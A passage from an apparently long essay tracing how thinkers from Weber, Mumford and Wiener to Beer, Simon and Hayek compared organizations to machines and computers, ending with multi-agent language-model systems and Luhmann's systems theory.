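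Mumford inferred the machine mainly from its product. He pointed to the precision of the Great Pyramid, whose sides differ in length by only 7.9 inches and whose stones have joints of one ten-thousandth of an inch. He also cited the gang names that workers had painted on the blocks, the many official titles on early seals, and an inscription in which an official lists the dignitaries who led troops under him. The titles are good evidence of an administration, but the inscription describes an army some two centuries after the Great Pyramid. None of this evidence shows what was in the workers' minds, although Mumford called them "slavishly undeviating".

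Some of his numbers were also wrong. The archaeologist Flinders Petrie had measured the joints between the casing stones in the 1880s and found they averaged about a fiftieth of an inch, which is superb masonry but two hundred times coarser than Mumford's figure. The figure of 100,000 men comes from the Greek historian Herodotus, who visited Egypt about two thousand years after the pyramid was built. Mark Lehner and Zahi Hawass, who have excavated the workers' town and cemetery at Giza since around 1990, put the workforce at between 10,000 and 25,000.

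Their finds suggest a less mechanical life than Mumford imagined. The town had large bakeries, and its rubbish contained bones from many cattle, sheep and goats. Skeletons from the cemetery show strain from heavy work, but also broken bones that had been set and healed. Gangs gave themselves names such as "Friends of Khufu" and "Drunkards of Menkaure", which suggests rivalry and team spirit. Most Egyptologists now think that a permanent skilled staff worked alongside conscripts who served in rotation, and reject the popular idea of a slave army. It is hard to know how willing the conscripts were.

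Mumford's claims about administration are better supported, because Egyptian officials under Khufu already kept the kind of written files that Weber described. In 2013 a team led by the French Egyptologist Pierre Tallet found papyri on the Red Sea coast that include the logbook of Merer, an inspector who led about forty men shipping limestone to Giza for the Great Pyramid. The log records where the crew was and what it did each day, and related papyri account for its food.

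### Offices that do not run like machines

Weber and Mumford both described organizations largely as seen from the top. From about 1940, sociologists studied what officials and workers actually did, and found that people follow rules too closely, ignore them, or use them against one another.

In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), Robert Merton argued that the discipline Weber admired can defeat its own purpose. A bureaucracy trains people to follow rules and promotes them for doing so, so they come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even when this does harm. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, although he had spent the time at an American base. The essay relies on illustrations,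 so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

Alvin Gouldner (1954) studied a gypsum mine and factory in the United States for *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy*. Workers and managers both ignored the no-smoking rule, except when the fire insurance inspector called. Both took the safety rules seriously because both had reasons to want them. When a new manager began to enforce rules that his predecessor had not enforced, the workers resented it. The miners, who faced more danger than the surface workers, resisted most successfully. Whether a rule worked therefore depended on who had wanted it and whom it served, and an observer could not have predicted this from the rule's text alone.

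In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), the French sociologist Michel Crozier described the factories of the French state tobacco monopoly, where impersonal rules settled almost everything. The main exception was when a machine would break down. Only the maintenance men could repair the machines, and they kept their knowledge to themselves. This gave them power over production workers and supervisors that the organization chart didn't show. Of these cases, Crozier's is the hardest to reconcile with Weber's account, because the informal power grew out of the rules themselves. As the rules covered more, control over the remaining uncertainty became more valuable.

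In *The Management of Innovation* (1961), Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker examined about twenty British firms, many of them Scottish companies trying to enter electronics. They called a firm "mechanistic" if it had fixed duties and sent decisions up a hierarchy, and "organic" if jobs changed with the problem and people consulted whoever knew most. A rayon mill with a steady market did well as a mechanistic firm. This structure didn't suit electronics, which changed so fast that new problems fell outside everyone's job description and piled up on the manager's desk. Many of the Scottish firms still failed to change, partly because departments were defending their status. The sample was small and not random, so it can't prove a general law, but the finding limits Weber's claim that bureaucracy is technically superior to every other form of organization.

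Weber could reply that an ideal type allows for exceptions, and he did admit that bureaucracy handles unusual individual cases badly. But the comparison with a machine needs more than an ideal type, because a machine's parts must do what the design requires, and the parts of a real office are people with careers, friends and grievances. An organization might still be intelligent in some other sense, perhaps because its members depart from the rules when the rules are stupid.

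### Weber and Mumford in writing on AI

Mumford has a direct link to AI research through Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum thanked Mumford and drew on his earlier history of the clock to argue that tools change how people see the world. He did not claim that organizations are AIs. Kate Crawford, in *Atlas of AI* (2021), calls AI itself a megamachine because it depends on mines, supply chains and poorly paid workers whom its users rarely see. Loeb's *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail* applies the concept to digital technology more widely. Both writers keep Mumford's point that people remain part of the machine.

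Researchers in public administration are the most likely to cite Weber. In *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Form, and Discretion in Public Service* (2020), for example, Justin Bullock and colleagues asked how AI changes the discretion of officials in policing and health insurance. They treat AI as something bureaucracies use, whereas Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi compare AI with bureaucracy itself. Stross mentions neither Weber nor Mumford in his speech on slow AIs; readers later linked it to "congealed spirit" and the megamachine.

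## Cybernetics and the self-regulating organization

The machines that Weber and Mumford described carried out orders from the top, while the sociologists who visited real offices found people bending rules to handle situations the orders didn't cover. After the Second World War, cybernetics offered a different model, a machine that detects and corrects its own errors. Norbert Wiener, who had worked during the war on aiming anti-aircraft guns at planes, defined the field in 1948 as the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine". Others soon applied cybernetics to companies and governments.

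### Negative feedback

A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. The temperature controls the heating, and the heating changes the temperature. Engineers call this loop feedback, or negative feedback when the correction opposes the error. The thermostat responds only to the temperature, whatever the cause, so it can correct for an open window as well as a frosty night.

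A firm can manage its stock in the same way. Suppose a bottle maker wants 1,000 crates in its warehouse and normally sells 100 a week. Each week it makes 100 crates plus half of any shortfall. One week it sells 140, which leaves it 40 crates short. If sales then return to normal, the shortfall drops to 20, then 10, then 5.

Feedback can also make errors worse. Suppose the stock reports reach the manager two weeks late, and each week she corrects the full reported error. The gap closes in the third week, but the reports still show it, so she keeps correcting for it, and by the fifth week the firm has 80 crates too many. After that the swings get bigger.

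In all these examples, somebody outside the feedback loop chose the goal. Feedback explains how a system keeps to a goal but not where the goal comes from, and Wiener came to worry about machines given the wrong goal.

### What Wiener said about organizations and computers

In December 1948 the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed Wiener's book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* under the headline "Vers la machine à gouverner" ("Towards the governing machine"). Triclot (2010) calls the headline sensational in *La machine à gouverner*. Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect information on production and markets, predict what was likely to happen, and find the most favourable decision. He thought a state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game and could offer everybody else a choice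 between ruin and planned cooperation. He wrote that, compared with it, "Hobbes' Leviathan was nothing but a pleasant joke".

Dubarle doubted that anyone would build the machine soon. It would need too much data, and people change their behaviour in response to what has just happened, so the rules of the game keep changing. He thought its predictions could be stable only if the masses stayed ignorant or if people willingly left decisions to a privileged few.

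Wiener replied that the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared that some people would use it to control the rest, or that politicians would govern by techniques as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. He thought both sides of the Cold War already had a governing machine of a sort, in the form of game theory, or something like it, used by a "machine-like group of men" who made policy.

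A few pages later, Wiener describes bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations as machines of flesh and blood. He argues that when an organization uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that they are alive, because whatever serves as an element in a machine "is in fact an element in the machine". He had just compared decision-making machines that can't learn to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which takes wishes literally and grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death. A machine that can learn is, for Wiener, like a genie in a bottle and may make decisions that people would never accept. He applies both images to organizations, although he calls the genie of a whole corporation a "figure of speech".

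Wiener's claim applies to organizations that deny people their "full right as responsible human beings", and he thought organizations could treat people better. The historian Steve Heims writes in an introduction to the 1989 reprint that Wiener used the first edition to protest against organizations in which all orders come from above and none go back up. In cybernetic terms, these organizations get no feedback from their members.

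Ten years later, Wiener (1960) discussed computers in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener warned that people might be unable to stop a fast machine in time, so they should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In one of his examples, the machine is a program that runs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and the factory's owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped.

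Wiener also wrote that trouble arises whenever two controllers work at very different speeds, whichever is faster. His example of a slow controller was science, for which fifty years are like a day in a person's life. This comes close to the idea of a slow AI, but the 1960 article applies it to science and political history, not to companies. Anyone who quotes the article's warning as a remark about corporations is combining it with the 1950 passage. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, connects the article with later discussions of AI risk.

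### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked how good a regulator can be. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) used "variety" for the number of distinct states something can be in, and argued that a good regulator stops variety in the outside world from reaching whatever it protects. For example, the better of two water baths is the one whose temperature record doesn't show how hot or cold it was outside.

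Suppose a regulator faces nine possible disturbances and has three possible responses. Ashby assumes that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. The regulator can therefore produce any given outcome for at most three disturbances, one per response, so nine disturbances lead to at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 different outcomes. Nine responses would be enough to produce the same outcome every time, if each disturbance had a response that led to it.

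Now suppose customers ring a complaints line with eight kinds of problem, and staff may read out only two scripts. On Ashby's assumption, the calls must end in at least four different ways, and at most two kinds of caller can get the result the company wants. Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turns the division into subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

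Eight problems have 3 bits of variety and two scripts have 1 bit, so the outcomes have at least 2 bits, or four different outcomes.

People often state a stronger version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects this version for ignoring buffers, which absorb disturbances without any response. A tortoise's shell is a buffer, and so is a warehouse that protects a firm from swings in sales. A bacterium copes with a complicated environment although it can only speed up or slow down its random movements.

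Cosma Shalizi's notes, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, call Ashby's law of requisite variety a very simple theorem with profound consequences. They list Herbert Simon, who studied organizations and helped found AI, among the people Ashby influenced. Ashby said the law owes nothing to experiment, since it concerns only how outcomes can be arranged in a table. Applying it to a real ministry is harder, because someone has to decide what counts as a separate disturbance, and that choice largely determines the answer. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, suggests that applying the law to institutions and nations is "more art than science".

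### Beer's viable system model

Stafford Beer, a British steel manager who became a consultant, is often called the father of management cybernetics (Medina, *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, 2006). Wiener certainly influenced him. A friend gave Beer Wiener's *Cybernetics* in 1950, and Beer wrote to Wiener, who invited him to MIT. In *Brain of the Firm* (1972), Beer set out the viable system model, which is based on the human nervous system and describes five functions that he thought every lasting organization must have.

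In a company that owns six bakeries, System 1 is the bakeries, each of which bakes and sells bread and mostly runs itself. System 2 passes figures among them and up to head office, so that two bakeries don't send vans to the same shops. System 3 is the operations director, who divides flour, staff and money among the bakeries and steps in when one of them can't solve a problem. System 4 is the planners, who look outside the company and ahead, and might notice that customers are giving up white bread. System 5 is the chief executive, who sets the company's direction and settles arguments between Systems 3 and 4, such as when the operations director wants the ovens full today and the planners want to replace them. Beer thought most firms of the time had no System 4.

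The model is partly a way of coping with Ashby's law. Head office could never prepare a response to every broken oven, so it leaves ovens to the bakeries and is alerted only to serious problems they fail to fix in time. Beer called these alerts algedonic signals, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. He also thought the structure repeats at every level, so each bakery has its own five systems and the company belongs to a larger system of the same kind.

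Beer's model is more detailed than Hobbes's list of joints and nerves because it specifies what each part has to do and what goes wrong without it. It is weaker evidence that a company is intelligent, because people carry out all five functions and Beer defined a viable system as one that survives, which doesn't require intelligence. He also found the same structure in single cells, so a firm that fits the model resembles a cell as much as a brain.

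### Project Cybersyn

In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at CORFO, Chile's state development agency, wrote to Beer for advice. Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalizing companies faster than it could find competent managers for them. Flores had once worked for Beer's consulting firm in Chile and wanted to use cybernetics to run the state sector. Beer arrived in November and explained the model to Allende, who asked for a system that would decentralize power and let workers take part. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who developed the theory of autopoiesis, later gave the team unofficial lectures.

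The design had four parts. A telex network called Cybernet would connect every nationalized firm to Santiago, starting with 400 unused telex machines the team found in storage. Software called Cyberstride would run on a single mainframe and check about five figures from each factory for signs of trouble. If a figure went out of range, the software would alert the factory's manager, who would have a set time to fix the problem before the alert went to the next level. A third team worked on a simulator of the Chilean economy. The last part was an operations room with seven chairs, wall screens, and large buttons for men who couldn't type.

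According to Medina, the telex network was the only part the government used regularly. Cyberstride produced its first printout in March 1972, but firms could send data only once a day, so Beer's "real-time" control was an exaggeration. The team finished a prototype of the operations room in December 1972, but it never became operational, and the simulator remained an experiment.

In October 1972 truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. Flores set up an emergency centre, where officials followed about 2,000 telexes a day on blocked roads, fuel and available trucks. Gustavo Silva, an energy official at CORFO, credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of 40,000 striking drivers. Medina thinks the network helped the government survive the strike. The evidence comes mostly from people on the government's side, and nobody can know what would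 have happened without the telexes. The network carried messages and people made the decisions, so the strike is poor evidence that the system worked as an electronic brain.

Medina also disputes parts of Beer's account. Beer said the system gave factories almost complete control of their affairs, because managers would hear about problems before their superiors did. But Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that his office sent results to CORFO without notifying the managers. Beer wanted workers to help build the factory models, but engineers often talked down to them or dealt only with management, and most workers never learned that Cybersyn existed. A team member who modelled textile factories wrote that it was "not even a halfway revolution".

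The opposite picture, of a socialist Big Brother, is also doubtful. The team planned to have only about a quarter of nationalized industries connected by May 1973, though the right-wing magazine *Qué Pasa* announced that the government was controlling Chileans by computer. Beer did warn that officials who took his tools without the rest of the design could turn them into "instruments of oppression". The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems.

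Ashby's law helps explain why Cybersyn could do so little. The system tracked production but had no response to inflation, hoarding and a lack of foreign credit, which caused much of the damage. Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn* that during a second strike in August 1973, the telex network helped officials find trucks and open roads but couldn't stop opponents from attacking the trucks. The military coup of 11 September ended the project. By then Flores had come to see the limits of technology in a political crisis, while Beer wanted to extend cybernetics to the whole of government.

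### Deutsch on steering the state

The political scientist Karl Deutsch had already used feedback to explain governments in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). He wanted scholars to think of government less in terms of power and more in terms of steering. The words "govern" and "cybernetics" both go back to the Greek word for a steersman.

According to Deutsch, a government's ability to steer depends on four quantities. Load is how much and how fast its situation changes, lag is the time it takes to respond, gain is the size of the response, and lead is how far ahead it predicts. The bottle maker with late reports had too much gain for such a long lag. A finance ministry that reacts strongly to old figures can make the same mistake by stimulating an economy that has already recovered.

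Deutsch defined power as the ability to afford not to learn. A strong government can make others adapt to it, so it can ignore bad news for longer than a weak one. He would also call an organization conscious if messages about its own messages fed back into its decisions, as when a cabinet acts on staff summaries of reports. He defined consciousness by how information flows, so an organization could meet his definition without feeling anything. His other concepts are hard to test. For example, scholars have no agreed way to measure a foreign ministry's gain, which is how strongly it reacts to new information.

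### Purposes and side effects

Beer held that "the purpose of a system is what it does", meaning that an observer should infer an organization's goals from its results and ignore good intentions. If a company says its complaints line exists to help customers, but most callers give up in the queue and the company saves money on refunds, then by this maxim the line's purpose is to save money on refunds.

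Taken literally, the maxim turns every side effect into a purpose. The blogger Scott Alexander raised this objection in 2025 with the example of a hospital that cures two-thirds of its cancer patients. The hospital tries to cure all of them, but the maxim implies that its purpose is to cure only two-thirds.

In 1943 Norbert Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow tied purpose to negative feedback, which suggests a way to test whether a result is a system's purpose: disturb the result and see whether the system restores it. If somebody opens a window, a thermostat brings the temperature back, but it does nothing to keep the gas bill constant. If managers respond to a shorter complaints queue by cutting staff until it is long again, the long queue is probably more than a side effect. The test can reveal a goal that nobody in the organization has stated.

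### Davies and the revival of Beer

The British writer Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, brought Beer back to a wide readership with *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). His central idea is the "accountability sink", an arrangement in which rules produce a decision and the people it harms can't reach anyone with the power to change it. In 1999, for example, staff of the airline KLM at Amsterdam's airport followed procedure and shredded 440 ground squirrels that had arrived without the right papers, a result that hardly anyone seems to have wanted.

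Davies explains such failures partly with Ashby's law. A rulebook can't include a response for every case, so an organization needs a way to pass unusual cases to someone with discretion. He argues that many companies have lost this ability. The doctrine that they should maximize shareholder returns gave managers one number to watch, and heavy debt left them little room for the long-term thinking that Beer assigned to System 4.

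Beer supports the idea Davies takes from him, that an organization can reach decisions none of its members intended. According to the book's publicity, Beer also made a broader claim in the 1950s, that people should regard organizations as artificial intelligences. This is probably a modern interpretation, since the term "artificial intelligence" dates only from 1955 and Beer modeled the firm on the nervous system.

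Some of Davies's readers think accountability sinks can be useful. Martin Sustrik, a programmer, argued in a 2025 essay that organizations sometimes need to limit accountability. Engineers report their mistakes more readily if they know that an inquiry won't blame them. Berrisford's doubt about applying Ashby's law to institutions also applies to Davies's argument, since nobody can count the cases and responses of a whole economy. And the pursuit of profit can't fully explain what happened to the squirrels, because KLM was acting on an order from the Dutch agriculture ministry, which had no shareholders.

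## Organizations as information processors, and AI modelled on organizations

Cybernetics explained how an organization can keep to a goal, but it explained less about how people inside it choose among many possible actions. The American political scientist Herbert Simon made that choice central to his work on administration. In the 1950s he applied ideas about organizations to AI, and his colleagues used computer programs to describe firms. An earlier exchange of this kind linked a French workshop with an English calculating machine.

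### A factory for logarithms

In the 1790s the French revolutionary government wanted new mathematical tables to go with its decimal measures. The engineer Gaspard de Prony took on the job and soon realised he would not live long enough to finish it by the usual methods. In an account from 1824, translated as *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he recalls opening Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* at random in a bookshop and finding the passage on dividing labour in a pin factory. He decided "to manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins".

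Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight skilled calculators used them to work out the top line of each sheet. Another 70 or 80 people filled in the remaining 99 lines using only addition and subtraction.

The workers could do this by using the method of differences. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, which grow by 2 each time. A worker who starts with 1, 3 and 2 can continue the table without multiplying: 1 + 3 = 4, then 3 + 2 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9. Logarithms follow a more complicated pattern, and repeated addition approximates them closely enough only over a short stretch, so the skilled calculators supplied new starting numbers for each sheet.

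De Prony says that each worker did 900 to 1,000 sums a day, and that the people with "the most limited intelligence" made the fewest errors. Parts of his account are doubtful. He says he had the idea while teaching at the École Polytechnique, but the school did not yet exist when the work began in 1793. Pay records also suggest that he never had more than about 25 human calculators at a time.

The English mathematician Charles Babbage studied de Prony's workshop while designing a machine to calculate tables. In an 1822 letter he estimated that the machine would cut the staff from 96 to 12, mainly by doing the additions. Ten years later, in a book on manufacturing, he used the workshop to argue that people can divide mental labour as they divide manual labour, so an employer need not pay a mathematician to add. The historian Lorraine Daston traces the idea of machine intelligence to a change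 in how people saw calculation, which came to look mechanical once people with almost no mathematics could do it.

Babbage's machine therefore had a documented precursor in an organization, but it replaced only the workshop's least skilled workers. People still had to choose the formulas and work out the starting numbers.

In a 1957 lecture, Simon joked that Adam Smith was the real inventor of the computer. *How Adam Smith's Idea of the Division of Labor Led to the Digital Computer* (Conversable Economist, 2019) quotes the lecture at length.

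### Why limited minds need organizations

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon argued that nobody can make a fully rational choice alone. That would require listing every option, knowing what would follow from each, and judging in advance how good those results would be. Real people think of only a few options and know little about their consequences.

Simon treated a decision as a conclusion drawn from premises, some factual and others about what is worth having. An organization helps its members decide by supplying many of these premises. Suppose a bank clerk has to decide on a loan. The rules specify which applicants to consider, the records office tells her that this one has missed two payments, and her manager tells her that the bank wants fewer bad debts this year. Her problem is then much smaller than working out the best use of the bank's money, and she can probably solve it.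 Simon concluded that "the rational individual is, and must be, an organized and institutionalized individual".

This is a better reason than legal personality for calling an organization intelligent, because it explains how a group can deal with problems too large for any one member. It also explains how a group of sensible people can do something foolish. If the records office is wrong about the missed payments, the clerk can reason correctly and still turn away a good customer.

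Simon also doubted that organizations optimize. Gigerenzer and Goldstein write in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that he studied budgeting in Milwaukee's recreation department and found that managers made small changes to last year's budget instead of comparing every possible use of the money. He later called this kind of choice satisficing, which means stopping at the first option that is good enough. A firm that satisfices can still do harm, but it has less reason than a paperclip maximizer to turn the whole world into its product. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi use Simon's account of limited minds to compare language models with bureaucracies and markets.

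### The Logic Theorist on index cards

In 1955 and 1956 Simon developed the Logic Theorist, a program that proves theorems in logic. His collaborators were Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. To prove a statement B, the program could look for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A. Trying every possible sequence of steps would have taken far too long, so it used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to pick promising ones.

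Newell and Simon tried the program on people before it ran on a computer. *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the account in Simon's memoir, *Models of My Life*, where he describes the scene as "nature imitating art imitating nature". One evening in January 1956, Simon gathered his wife, their three children (aged nine, eleven and thirteen) and some graduate students in a university building and gave each of them an index card. Some cards held the instructions for one subroutine, a part of the program with its own job. Others held contents of the program's memory, such as the axioms of logic. Each person acted only when the person holding the routine one level above called on them. The group proved the theorems it was given.

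Newell and Simon (1956) subtitled *The Logic Theory Machine*, their report on the program, "A Complex Information Processing System", a phrase that fits people with cards as well as a computer. Shaw later got the program running on a machine. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics.

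The scene looks like a small version of de Prony's workshop, but the comparison was made only in hindsight. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein pointed it out, Simon replied that he had never thought of it and was "delighted by the thought".

Simon's own research on organizations was a more direct influence. He later said it was "no accident" that the first people to use computers in this way had already been studying how decision makers process information, both in organizations and at an Air Force early warning station. Without that work, he thought, he and Newell would have been "just as blind as the engineers and mathematicians". Simon was describing his own originality decades later, so he may have overstated it. He did concede that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had independently thought of using computers to model reasoning with symbols, so the study of organizations was one of several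 routes into AI.

The card exercise showed that a group can carry out an AI program even if none of its members understands the whole proof. But Newell and Simon had written all the cards, whereas nobody has written a complete program for a ministry or a carmaker, and employees there do a great deal that written instructions don't cover.

### Firms as programs

Simon's colleagues Richard Cyert and James March used computer programs to describe how firms behave. Their book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) describes the firm as a coalition of people with conflicting goals, who attend to those goals one at a time and look for a new solution only when something goes wrong. They rejected the economist's picture of a firm that maximizes profit.

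Cyert and March ran their most precise test in a department store, where they studied how one department set its prices and wrote the procedure as a program. For an ordinary item, the program divided the cost by 0.6 and moved the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost the store $6 would sell for $9.95. Other rules covered special sales and markdowns. Cyert and March counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real price to the cent. The program correctly predicted 188 of 197 ordinary prices (about 95 percent), 56 of 58 sale prices (about 97 percent) and 140 of 159 markdowns (about 88 percent).

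These very good results show that a few rules could stand in for an experienced employee. They are weaker evidence that the store was intelligent, because the researchers had taken the rules from the same department whose prices they predicted, and because a store that sets prices by rote resembles the automaton judge Weber described.

Cyert and March also simulated competition between two firms. Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's who later became a leading AI researcher, worked with them on a version published in 1959. *Historical Roots of the A Behavioral Theory of the Firm Model* calls the 1963 model arguably the first computer model to include organizational concepts in a substantial theory. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* reports that a later version matched five of eight general findings about markets with few sellers and partly matched two more.

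In 1972, Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published "A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice", about organizations, mainly universities, that hardly seem to solve problems at all. In their account, problems, solutions, people and occasions for decisions arrive more or less independently, and the outcome depends on which of them happen to coincide. For example, a committee that meets to choose a dean may spend the afternoon discussing parking because the people who care about parking attended.

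Their simulation had ten decision makers, ten choices and twenty problems. Each problem needed a certain amount of energy, and the group could make a choice once the people working on it had enough energy for all the problems attached to it. Problems could also move to other choices. The group therefore often made a choice before any problem had reached it, or after its problems had left, and solved nothing. In most versions of the simulation, such choices were more common than choices that solved problems.

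The political scientists Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts argued in 2001 that the program did not match the theory it was meant to represent. Its decision makers tended to move together from choice to choice, which is much more orderly than the verbal description suggests. The model shows that organized people can make decisions without optimizing anything, but not how many real organizations work that way.

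### Prices as signals, and the market as an old computer

The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek also started from the limits of what one person can know. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued against central planning because much of the knowledge an economy uses is local and changes quickly. A shipper may know that a particular boat is sailing half-empty this week, and nobody could collect every such fact in one office.

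Hayek's example was tin. If somebody finds a new use for it, or a source of supply disappears, the price rises. Manufacturers who already use tin respond to the higher price by using less, and they needn't know which of these has happened.

In an invented example, existing users want 120 − 2*p* tonnes of tin at a price of *p*, and mines supply 4*p* tonnes. Supply equals demand at a price of 20, when users buy 80 tonnes. Then a new industry appears that needs 30 tonnes whatever the price. Now 150 − 2*p* = 4*p*, so the price rises to 25 and the mines supply 100 tonnes. The higher price leads existing users to cut back from 80 tonnes to 70, even if they have never heard of the new industry.

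In praising the price system, which nobody had designed, Hayek wrote that it was "more than a metaphor" to call it a kind of machinery for registering change, or a system of telecommunications.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that a socialist planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short. In "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967 after his death, he said planners could now solve the equations on a computer in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", although he accepted that computers had limited capacity and that markets would keep some of their uses.

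A computer can solve 150 − 2*p* = 4*p*, but Hayek's objection is that the planner doesn't know the numbers 150, 2 and 4. The manufacturers may not know them either until the price reaches 25 and they find out how much tin they can do without. Lange had a good answer to how a planner could do the calculation, but not to where the data would come from. Cybersyn's planners in Chile, who saw only a few figures from each factory, later had the same problem.

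Both economists thought of the market as something that computes, but neither said that it wants anything.

### AI programs with managers and markets

AI researchers often borrowed the vocabulary of organizations without necessarily copying their structure. At a conference in 1958, Oliver Selfridge presented Pandemonium, a design for recognising patterns such as letters and Morse code. He called its parts demons. Some look for simple features, such as a horizontal bar. Others each stand for one letter and shout louder the more of its features are present, and a decision demon picks the loudest. The program learns by changing the weight of each feature and replacing demons that contribute little. The design resembles an office where specialists report upwards and poor performers are replaced, but Selfridge did not base it on a theory of organizations, and its name comes from Milton's capital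 of Hell.

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky argued that a mind consists of many small agents that have no minds of their own. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder calls on Add, which calls on Find, Get and Put. Minsky compared such arrangements to hierarchies of supervisors and subordinates, using organizations to explain minds rather than the reverse. He also pointed out that hierarchies fail when two agents need each other's help, since neither can then be in charge. In his view, an important part of mental growth is "acquiring new administrative ways to use what one already knows".

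Reid Smith's contract net protocol (1980), a way for several computers to share work, is closer to a direct copy of business practice. One computer acts as manager and announces a task, the others bid according to how well they could do it, and the manager awards a contract to the best bidder. The winner can divide the task again and hire subcontractors. In 1981 Mark Fox, who worked at Simon's university, explicitly applied organization theory to groups of computers in "An Organizational View of Distributed Systems". He argued that programs, like people, have limited capacity for information, and that designers could therefore choose between hierarchies and markets for some of the same reasons firms do.

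In 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler cited Hayek in a set of papers on what they called agoric open systems, after the Greek word for a marketplace. They proposed that programs should buy and sell memory, processing time and services from one another. A program that could wait until night would pay less than one that needed an answer immediately, and scheduling them would not require central information about why either was running. The designers would still have to decide who starts with money and what counts as property, which are matters of law in real markets.

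### Companies of language models

Large language models made it easy to copy organizations in detail, because a developer can assign a role in plain English. In 2023 the research systems ChatDev and MetaGPT arranged language models as software companies. ChatDev's roles included a chief executive, a programmer and a tester. In MetaGPT, a product manager, an architect and engineers passed standard documents to one another, much as Weber's officials worked from files.

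Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans an investigation, assigns parts of it to subordinate agents that search in parallel, and combines what they find. A separate agent then checks the citations. On Anthropic's own test, this system did 90.2 percent better than a single agent using the same model as the lead agent. It also used about 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat. Early versions sometimes created 50 subordinate agents for a simple question. Anthropic found the design a poor fit for most programming, where the parts of a task depend heavily on one another.

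Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had similar trouble organizing hundreds of agents to work on single projects. In January 2026 it reported that agents with equal status avoided difficult tasks and delayed one another, so that 20 of them got about as much done as two or three. It had more success with planners that set tasks, workers that carried them out, and a judge that decided whether to continue. An extra role for checking quality and settling conflicts created more bottlenecks than it removed.

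Both accounts come from companies describing their own products, and a team of agents may do better only because it uses more computing power. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of teamwork from that of computing power by giving single agents and teams the same tools and token budgets. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on four sets of tasks, using models from three companies. In one kind of team, agents worked separately and pooled their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, talked among themselves, or did both.

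A team of agents with a coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On planning tasks from the game *Minecraft*, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. The agents used much of their computing budget to communicate, which left less for the problem. Agents that worked separately also let far more errors through than those with a coordinator. Burns and Stalker had similarly found that the same structure could serve British firms well or badly, depending on the work.

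Adding agents also tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45 percent of the tasks. Simon would probably have expected this. If organizations exist to make up for the limits of individual minds, a more capable mind should need less organization, at least for tasks it can manage alone.

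## Organizations as systems that do not consist of people

Herbert Simon's theory of organizations began with people, whose limited minds need help to decide. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), a lawyer and civil servant before he became an academic, kept Simon's idea that decisions are based on premises, but argued that an organization consists of decisions, not of people. He borrowed a theory of the living cell to explain how decisions alone could form an organization.

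### The cell that makes itself

In the early 1970s Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, the biologists who lectured to the Cybersyn team, introduced the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". It describes a system that uses its existing components to produce new ones. A cell's enzymes turn food into new enzymes and material for the membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes close enough together to keep reacting. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own machines.

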